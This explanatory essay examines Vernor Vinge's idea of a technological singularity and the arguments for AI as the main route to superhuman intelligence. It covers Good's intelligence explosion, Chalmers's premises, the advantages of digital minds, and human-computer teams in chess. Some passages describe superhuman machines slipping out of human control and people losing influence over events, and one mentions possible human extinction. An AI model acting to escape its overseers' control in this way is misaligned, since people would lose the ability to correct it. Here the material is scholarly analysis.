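# Superhuman artificial intelligence as a route to the technological singularity

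## What Vinge predicted and how he defined the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones, and after which people can no longer predict, or perhaps influence, events. Most writers on the subject have in mind a singularity brought about by artificial intelligence (AI). The name and the modern form of the idea come from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who wrote science fiction and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He left the university in 2000 to write full-time, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*.

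Vinge first used the phrase in 1982, on a panel at a conference of AI researchers. It first appeared in print in his column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. The column likened the coming change to the centre of a black hole. Vinge also complained, as a novelist, that if minds greater than ours are on their way, nobody can write a realistic story about an interstellar future, and an author who wants to set a plot more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war before then to keep the world intelligible.

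Vinge gave the full statement ten years later, at a March 1993 symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards, whether or not governments tried to stop it. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), that winter. Vinge annotated and defended the paper for most of the next two decades, and some of the later remarks are clearer than the original.

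### The definition

In his 1993 paper, Vinge defined the singularity as the point where people have to discard their existing models of the future because technology has created something more intelligent than a human being. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he explained that once the creative impetus no longer comes from us, what it produces is in some sense unknowable to us. A forecaster can guess what a rival company or a foreign government will do because their people think roughly as the forecaster does, but nobody can predict a mind of a higher order this way.

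The word "singularity" predates Vinge's use of it. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for one of the founders of computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam does not make clear which of them chose the word, but Vinge attributes it to von Neumann. The passage does not mention thinking machines. It appears next to von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. The article also describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata, but Ulam does not connect that theory to the singularity.

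Vinge thought von Neumann meant normal progress, only faster. In his view this missed the main thing, because "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhuman intelligence, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had forecast in 1969.

By Vinge's definition, a boom in chip-making or a run of scientific discoveries is not evidence of a singularity unless something smarter than people is behind it. But the 1993 paper doesn't specify how much smarter it must be, or at what. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), the notes for a later talk, describes creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that outperformed every living mathematician but could not run a business would fail this demanding standard.

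"Singularity" also has a mathematical meaning that is easy to confuse with Vinge's. A quantity that doubles every ten years grows exponentially, but it is finite at every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (ten years, then five, then two and a half), the times add up to twenty years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year twenty and the quantity passes every finite limit. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No physical quantity can grow this way, so such a curve mostly shows that the model behind it must break down somewhere.

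Vinge's idea of the singularity does not require anything to grow to infinity. In his notes for a conference speech, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the mathematical analogy as the loss of some regular property at a place where nothing need become infinite. The talk's bibliography lists a paper by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette on finite-time singularities in world population and economic indices, with the comment that they had reached strangeness in the near future from "a very different direction". Whether a growth curve is merely exponential or fits an explosion to infinity therefore does not settle whether Vinge was right.

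Critics have sometimes objected to a sense of "singularity" that Vinge did not use. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, gave his views in *The Singularity*, a special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* by Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues (2008). He disliked the term because a singularity is a state in which some value goes to infinity. That objection does not apply to Vinge's definition. Hawkins also made a better objection, that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially and always meets limits, which applies to any runaway process, whatever it is called.

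### The routes

The 1993 paper lists four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity;
- connections between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

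Vinge took the number of routes on his list as a reason for confidence, since if one line of research failed, the others would remain. But the routes are less independent than this suggests. He wrote in 1993 that all of them except biology depend on better computer hardware. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), the version in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, includes comments he added in 2003, in which he admits that biology also depends on hardware, if indirectly, so a long stall in computing would have set back every route.

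By 2008 the four routes had become five scenarios, which Vinge described in an essay in the collection by Zorpette and colleagues. The first is the AI scenario, in which superhuman AI is created in computers. In the intelligence amplification (IA) scenario, interfaces with computers enhance human intelligence. In the biomedical scenario, people improve the working of their own brains. The last two scenarios divide the old network route. In the Internet scenario, humanity together with its networks and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the scenario Vinge called Digital Gaia, the many small processors embedded in everyday objects become effective enough to count as one, and "reality itself would wake up". Vinge expected some combination of the five.

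AI comes first in both lists, as it does in the lists from the 2005 and 2010 talks, but this order doesn't show that Vinge ranked it first. In 1993 he wrote that people who talk about creating superhuman minds usually imagine an AI project, then called IA very likely the much easier route. His emphasis seems to shift later. In the host's summary of Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, a public lecture in San Francisco, AIs drive the transformation once they can educate themselves.

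### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) published an argument that sets AI apart from many other powerful inventions. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that surpasses people at every such activity therefore surpasses them at designing machines, and can design better ones than people can.

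Those better machines would be better designers in turn, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes this proviso in full, but many later quotations drop it. Vinge thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but shied away from the disturbing part, which is that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

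Most of Good's argument is hard to dispute, but it depends on the step from "better than human designers" to "able to improve on itself". The reasoning is roughly that human designers build the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it ought to be able to beat their best work, which is itself. That holds if a better machine is possible, and if the first machine's extra skill is enough to make up for any added difficulty in finding the next improvement. Good's two steps establish neither condition. They also don't specify how quickly the improvements come, so a series of machines that each took twenty years to design its successor would satisfy them.

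People now usually call the process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI contributes to the design of better AI, which then contributes more. This requires less than Good's account did, because a system only has to be useful at AI research, not better than everyone at everything. The loop can therefore begin while people still do much of the work.

Good's forecasts were partly right. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. He also believed that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, but the engineers who built the present systems made a lot of progress without much of that understanding.

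### The post-human era

Vinge calls the period after the singularity the post-human era. Its defining feature is that minds greater than human ones, rather than people, drive events, though people might still be alive.

Vinge repeatedly compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals. An animal species solves most new problems only as fast as natural selection, which tests each variation on living creatures. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations much faster than people would be to us what we are to other animals. He saw no reason why these machines would not create still more intelligent ones, in less time.

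Vinge offered few details about life in such a world. In his notes for the 2007 lecture *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he compared our chance of imagining it to a flatworm's chance of imagining opera. The 1993 paper mentions human extinction as one possibility. Another, perhaps worse, is a world that keeps minds of about human level as components, some of them doing only signal processing. Vinge was a little more optimistic by 2010, when he suggested that the new minds would want ordinary humans around as a backup in case of disaster. By then he had also compared the coming era to the Cambrian explosion of about half a billion years ago, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over some millions of years. He thought the coming era might produce as much variety in decades.

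Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-level mind that runs faster. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would live through a year in about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and would surely think of a way out. Strong superhumanity is a mind of a higher kind. Vinge used the example of a dog to show why speed alone does not produce it, asking whether a thousand years of "doggy living" in a dog's mind run very fast would add up to any human insight. At a millionfold speed-up those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but they would only make the dog more experienced.

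Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind is a good one, but it is weaker evidence about human minds. Unlike dogs, humans write things down, and they went from stone tools to computers largely by building on what earlier generations had learned. A thousand fast years of human-level thought could therefore achieve things that a thousand years of dog thought could not. The NASA text also has a parenthesis, missing from the magazine version, in which Vinge allows that things might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. This exception is important because a fast human-level mind that was good at AI design could do the rewiring itself, and weak superhumanity would then be a stage on the way to the strong kind. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what the post-human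 era would be like.

### The forecast

Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the previous thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based his prediction mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the raw computing power of the human brain and extended the hardware trend to find when computers would match it. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted Moravec's figure of ten to forty years. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. Vinge thought that thinking machines would also need software that would take many false starts, so he expected them to arrive only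 once hardware was well past the level of the brain.

The uncertain part of the prediction was the estimate of the brain's computing power. Some people at the workshop thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most scientists believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about fifteen years, and closing the larger one takes about fifty, until the early 2040s. But Vinge thought that if the larger gap was the true one, there might never be a singularity, because engineers might fail to automate the design work that kept hardware improving, and its performance would level off in the early 2000s.

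By 2003, Vinge had come to think the strongest objection was that the hardware might arrive but nobody would manage to organise it. He put this as a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware under it. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what they can do. People still ask how much a doubling of inputs adds.

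Vinge nevertheless kept to the window he had set, which now has four years left. He reaffirmed it in 2003, 2008 and 2010, assuming no great catastrophe. But in the September 2005 talk he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" and only the most likely of the futures that were not disasters. He died in March 2024, aged 79, as Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died* reported.

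### Terms, and two disputes

Some vocabulary has changed since 1993. Developers now make AI systems mostly by training, which means repeatedly adjusting a neural network's many numerical settings until its outputs fit a mass of examples or score well on set tasks. Compute is the computing power used for training, for experiments or for running the finished system. As methods improve, it takes less compute to reach a given level of ability, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Vinge based his forecast almost entirely on hardware, so he did not account for such gains separately.

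Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts hours to weeks and gives no clear warning, while a soft one spreads over years. Vinge changed these durations over time. In his 2003 comments, a hard takeoff could take a few hundred hours and a soft one decades, perhaps more than a century. In his September 2005 talk, a hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and a soft one only "years". Neither set of definitions covers a takeoff that lasts several months.

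People disagree about which route to the singularity will come first. Those who expect it to be AI mostly rely on some form of Good's argument. Others, including Vinge in 1993, thought it would be easier to build on human brains. The technology investor Esther Dyson told Zorpette and colleagues in 2008 that the singularity that interested her would come from biology rather than machines.

The other dispute is about speed, and it divides even people who agree on AI. Vinge leaned towards a hard takeoff. In a passage of his 2008 essay, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagines a research group whose experiment finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. Since then, a camp has emerged that expects AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in months. The gradualists include Moravec and the inventor Ray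 Kurzweil, both of whom Vinge listed under soft takeoff, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote for Zorpette and colleagues that the singularity "will be a period, not an event". Others expect no runaway at all. Hawkins thought that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly quite soon, but that no explosion would follow, because intelligence comes largely from training and experience, which a machine would need time to acquire.

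## The case that artificial intelligence is the most direct route

People who call AI the most direct route to superhuman intelligence may mean that it needs the fewest further inventions, that it will arrive first, or that it will improve fastest after it passes the human level. An argument for one of these claims often gives little support to the others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the routes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and did not think AI needed the fewest inventions. The researcher Katja Grace summarised his comparison for an online reading group in *SRG 4*. On her account, biological enhancement and whole brain emulation (running a detailed computer copy of a particular brain) should both succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technology, while the path to AI is less clear and may be discontinuous. Bostrom wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence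 revolution might happen*, an article about the book for The Conversation, that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence but that we don't know which will get there first.

Bostrom favoured AI because the ultimate limits of information processing are far higher in machines than in a biological cortex, however enhanced. He argued that cleverer humans would be better at computer science, and so would bring forward the day when machines overtook them. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, describes him as defending AI as the most plausible route.

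Vinge, who favored intelligence amplification in 1993, wrote that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so it ought to be easier to build on what we have. Someone can accept that and still expect AI to arrive first or advance furthest.

### From human level to superhuman

Vinge dealt with this step in a sentence. If people can create the equal of a human in a machine, he wrote, "there is little doubt that more intelligent beings can be constructed shortly thereafter". The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the reasoning in full. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, built the argument from three premises:

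1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which he calls AI+.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which he calls AI++.

Each premise holds only in the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. The time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still think Vinge's "shortly" was wrong.

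Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks. Only a species that has evolved intelligence can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve, so its evolution on Earth does not show that it was likely. Bostrom gives this warning in a passage that Grace quotes in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, and Chalmers allows that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. In 2010 Chalmers also thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though fewer people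 would say that now.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. Machine learning, which developers used to build today's leading systems, does seem extendible because they can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. So the premise favours AI over emulation, though Chalmers expected that emulated brains could help to find an extendible method.

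Chalmers's argument depends heavily on his definition of "extendible", though. If a method is extendible, AI+ follows almost automatically, so the question is whether the method that reaches human level stays easy to improve beyond it. Chalmers mentions the possibility that humans are at or near the upper limit of intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence runs out at our own level. He finds both implausible, and argues that it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had recently reached an upper bound.

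The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a doubt that this reply does not fully answer. In remarks quoted by Brundage, he suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. We would then have computers as smart as people, with quick access to much more knowledge, but no superintelligence. His argument requires only that each further step be far harder than the last, not that humans already be at the very top. His supporting example is weaker, because the fact that whales and elephants have bigger brains than we do but aren't superintelligent shows only that size is not enough. It leaves open what a better-organised brain could do.

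Chalmers's third premise, a precise version of Good's argument, rests on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence will have grown a hundredfold after 49 generations, an increase Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for AI++. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

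Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He still expects that gains would more likely grow than shrink, because small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have produced nothing important. But the gap between Turing and an average person was probably not small in the ability that mattered.

 

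Another obstacle Chalmers discusses is that an ability might amplify itself without improving others. To avoid relying on a single thing called intelligence, he restates the argument for any ability whose growth improves the capacity to build systems with more of it, such as programming. Programming ability might then grow explosively, while other abilities would grow only to the extent that they correlate with it. He finds such a correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. This obstacle matters for Vinge's demanding definition, under which the new minds must surpass us in every intellectual and creative respect.

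The other obstacle is a choice to stop, which Chalmers thinks is the most likely way for the intelligence explosion to fail. People might prevent the research, or AI+ systems might conclude that creating successors is not in their interest.

### The advantages of a digital mind

Chalmers's argument leaves open how long each generation takes and how much it can do. The usual reasons for expecting AI to improve quickly come from comparing computers with brains. Bostrom's book lists ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala (2012) describes many of the same advantages in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*.

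Speed is the most obvious advantage of computers over brains. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs about 2 billion cycles, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, and between processors at up to the speed of light. For any two parts to exchange signals within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain has to fit into about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet.

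A digital mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster than we do, because the brain makes up for slow parts by using billions of them at once, and a processor may need many cycles to do what a neuron does in one. Sotala also cites Amdahl's law, under which the part of a task that has to run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. If a thousand processors can share 95 per cent of a task, they finish the whole task only about twenty times faster than one processor would. They could still tackle a larger problem in the same time, and even a small gain in speed adds up, since a mind that ran 10 per cent faster would have more than an extra month each year.

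The ability to copy digital minds may matter more than their speed. A person takes nine months to gestate and then, by Sotala's estimate, two to three decades to become productive, depending on the work, and inherits none of what the parents learned. A copy of a digital mind starts with everything the original knew and needs only the hardware it runs on. A laboratory with one good digital AI researcher would therefore have as many as its computers could run.

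Digital minds would also be easier to edit. Researchers, or the minds themselves, could try a change on thousands of copies, test them, and delete those that came out worse. Sotala points out that improvements in software can be larger than improvements in hardware. On one production-planning benchmark, performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. Production planning is a precisely defined problem, however, and nobody knows whether general intelligence could be improved as much.

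Finally, digital minds might share memories. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. This requires the copies to store knowledge in a common format, which brains do not.

Speed and copying are advantages of digital minds over biological ones, but an emulated brain would also have them, so they do not favour AI over emulation. Editing and shared memory do favour AI. Each brain stores its concepts in its own way, so the first emulations could not simply swap memories, and a brain that neuroscientists did not yet understand would be hard to edit.

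Shorter generations speed up improvement but do not raise its limit. If a human generation takes 25 years, from conception to useful work, and an AI developer needs six months to produce each new model, fifty generations of AI fit into one human generation. If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 steps, or 24 and a half years for AI. People who bred or engineered cleverer children with the same gain per generation would need 1,225 years. If the gains shrank as in Chalmers's example, both would stall at about 21 per cent above their starting level, though AI would stall sooner.

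This comparison is fair to genetic enhancement but less fair to intelligence amplification, because developers can also replace people's tools every few months, even though the brain using them stays the same. A new model is also not a generation in Good's sense if people did most of the design work.

Sotala's main caveat is that most of these advantages, apart from hardware and copying, depend on how easily minds can be modified. General intelligence might have a compact theory, or it might be a collection of special tricks that designers have to improve one at a time. Sotala also imagined an AI built to be easy to understand and able to read its own design documents. Today's trained networks are not built that way, and no document explains what each of their numerical settings does. Developers can still experiment on copies of them, which requires less understanding.

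### Why AI might arrive first

These advantages don't matter if every other route succeeds before AI does. One reason to expect AI early is that it does not have to copy the brain. Vinge thought AI was the harder route because its builders would first have to understand human nature and then reproduce all of it in a machine. Most of this work is unnecessary if a machine can reach the same ability another way.

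Artificial intelligence requires fewer separate technologies than whole brain emulation. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, emulation needs scanners that capture a brain in sufficient detail, software that turns the scans into a working model, and computers that can run the model. AI needs only sufficiently powerful computers and a method that works. It may also need less computing power. Sotala gives estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second for running an emulation in real time, and 10^11 to 10^14 for an AI that does not have to reproduce biological detail. The lower figures were guesses about machines nobody had designed, so they show little more than what might be possible. They also leave out training, which takes far more computation than running one copy of the finished system.

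In the article for The Conversation, Bostrom argued that efforts to emulate a brain would probably contribute to AI that borrows a few principles from biology well before anyone had a usable copy of a person. In a survey that Grace describes, none of the 100 most cited AI authors who replied chose emulation as an approach likely to contribute to human-level machine intelligence, while 46 per cent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence did. A later forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work.

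The other reason to expect AI early is competition. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told Chalmers that they did not expect the US government to prevent the creation of AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first.

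AI can attract investment throughout its development because even partial advances have commercial value. A program that can only translate, or only write code, already earns money that can pay for the next one. A brain scan that captures nine-tenths of the connections might interest neuroscientists, but it would not do anyone's job, so emulation has to rely much more on patient funders.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, partial advances in intelligence amplification are also profitable, and often come from the same products. A coding assistant, for example, is an AI product that amplifies the abilities of the programmer who uses it. Second, more funding may not speed up progress much. Brundage reports that Grace looked for evidence that funding for a technology strongly affects its later rate of progress and found surprisingly little.

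### Whether human data sets a ceiling

Today's leading systems learned much of what they can do from human writing, which suggests a way the extendible method could fail. A system that learns to imitate people should become as good as people and then stop improving, because its examples contain nothing better.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player whose games it had learned from. They explain this by temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable answer. If each player finds the best move in a position 60 per cent of the time and otherwise blunders in their own way, a model that imitated them exactly would also blunder 40 per cent of the time. At a low temperature, the model nearly always chooses the most common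 move, which is the best one, so it rarely blunders. Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature can produce this effect, but it does not help where most players make the same mistake.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill denoising in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and add two more ways for a model to surpass its sources. In skill selection, the model learns from many specialists and draws on the right one for each question. In skill generalisation, it combines their knowledge to answer questions that none of them could. The researchers studied these three ways in an artificial setting, where simulated experts generated the training data from their own areas of knowledge, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped.

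These results refute the simple version of the objection, but not every version. A model that made no careless mistakes and had every specialist's knowledge would outperform any single person, and might count as AI+. But it could still be just a very good summary of what humanity already knows. Only generalisation could take it beyond that knowledge, and we cannot infer from success with simulated experts how far a model would generalise with real experts.

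The better reply is that developers can also train a system by means other than imitation, using tasks that can be scored without human judgment. The rules of chess determine who won, and a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, so human examples don't limit how high the system can score.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude cannot have copied a proof from its training data. According to Alpöge, he guided the search and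 Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

The proof is strong evidence that AI is not limited to human-level ability in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as running a company or judging a policy, where results can't be checked quickly and reliably and developers depend more on human examples and opinions.

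### Searle and Penrose

In 1993 Vinge named two critics, the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, whose arguments, if valid, might mean that there would never be a singularity. Only Penrose's argument concerns what machines can do, although the two critics are often mentioned together.

Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position, so even a perfect emulation of a brain need not have a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he notes that the argument for superintelligence does not depend on settling this dispute. We can define intelligence by behaviour alone, and a system whose outputs appear superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. Searle's objection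 therefore applies only to the word "awake" in Vinge's description of the AI route.

The Riemann proof is a good example of how far an AI's performance can exceed what people understand. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. The proof also doesn't establish whether Claude understood anything, which is consistent with Searle's argument that correct output is not enough to show understanding.

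Penrose's objection concerns performance. Like the philosopher J. R. Lucas before him, he based his argument on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Both argued that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given system cannot prove, and that their thinking therefore cannot be a computation. Penrose proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

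Chalmers replies that such a brain would still be a mechanical system, and that engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes. A singularity would therefore still be possible in principle, since it does not require an ordinary computer. But if Penrose were right, computer scientists would have to wait for physicists to find the processes and for engineers to harness them, and AI would no longer be the most direct route in any sense.

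The results of 2026 make Penrose's view less likely but do not refute it. A proof in Lean is written in a formal system, so a computer could in principle find it by searching for long enough, and Penrose's argument does not deny this. But he expected mathematics to be where human insight shows what computers lack, and an ordinary computer program has now supplied a crucial idea for the most famous open problem in the field. Even if people have non-computational insight, a machine can apparently make a lot of progress in mathematics without it.

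## The case for other routes, and how each has fared since 1993

In 1993 Vinge called intelligence amplification (IA) "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI", because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Someone who extends a human mind starts with perception, language and common sense. He also thought IA was already under way, mostly through people who didn't see their work that way. He wrote that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence.

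The argument has a gap, because even though evolution has solved the problems, anyone who wants to add to a brain still has to know where to connect the addition and what signals to send. That takes some of the same understanding of human minds that Vinge thought AI would need. AI developers later drew on human minds too, by training their systems on what people had written. This gave the systems many of the abilities that people had evolved, without requiring a theory of the brain.

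Vinge had hoped to show that IA was clearly safer than AI, but admitted that he couldn't. He argued that humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", while a machine designed from scratch might be more benign. Vinge (2005) repeated the warning through his friend Mike Gannis, who said he would trust only himself to become a god first. Vinge's remedy was to encourage public research, so that as many people as possible would benefit. He still saw an advantage in IA, because amplified researchers might keep up with events near the runaway and think about them, even if they couldn't slow them down.

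### People working with computers

In 1993, Vinge proposed that some chess tournaments admit teams of a person and a computer. He hoped this would do for intelligence amplification (IA) what letting computers into tournaments had done for AI. Such a team needs a strong program and a person who knows when to overrule it, and the second requirement proved harder to meet.

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he and Veselin Topalov played the first match in which both sides could consult a computer, and drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the idea was to create the highest level of chess ever played.

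For some years, teaming people with computers seemed to work in chess. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online "freestyle" tournament that let entrants use any help they liked. Kasparov, quoted on the blog Teeming Multitudes (2010), credited their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into the right positions. That skill was enough to beat grandmasters who understood chess far better and rivals with more computing power.

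In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared about 850 performances by freestyle entrants from 2005 to 2008 with as many by computers playing alone. He evaluated the moves with a stronger program from 2013. Of the 100 performances that matched that program's preferred moves most often, 85 were by freestyle entrants. But the freestyle entrants' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors. The human contribution was therefore probably real but smaller than the story of the two amateurs suggests.

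By 2014 mixed teams of humans and programs had only a slight lead over programs playing alone. Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the teams led by 53.5 points to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds, which corresponds to an advantage of about 40 points on the Elo scale of chess strength. The teams had scored 20 of their 24 wins with the white pieces, and Nickel concluded that they mainly exploited advantages from the opening. Against a private program on powerful hardware they only tied, with four wins each and 22 draws. The humans helped by comparing programs, choosing between moves that the programs rated equally and deciding which lines deserved more analysis. They also used up time and made operating mistakes.

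In 2017 a program without human help won a similar tournament, and the best mixed team came third. Choosing between programs has since been automated too. *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, describes a system that combines up to ten chess AIs and switches to another when one gets stuck. The system is based on AlphaZero and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

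Gwern Branwen, quoted by avturchin (2018) in *Gwern about centaurs*, judged that the era of mixed teams of people and computers had lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. A commenter objected that these games have complete information and few options, unlike most of what people do. Gwern replied that enthusiasts for mixed teams had been happy to generalise from chess while it suited them. That is a fair criticism of the enthusiasts, but it doesn't answer the objection. Chess also gives Vinge's side a little support, because mixed teams still had an edge 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so people did not become useless as soon as the machine was stronger. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move. A former highly ranked player argues in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* that people still find mistakes in published openings that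 computers can't easily spot, but that doing so takes a lot of time.

Researchers have tested mixed teams at many other tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and combine the results of 420 papers on people who worked with generative AI. It measured differences in standard deviations so that unlike tasks could be compared. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70 per cent of unassisted people. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the team scored 0.35 below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

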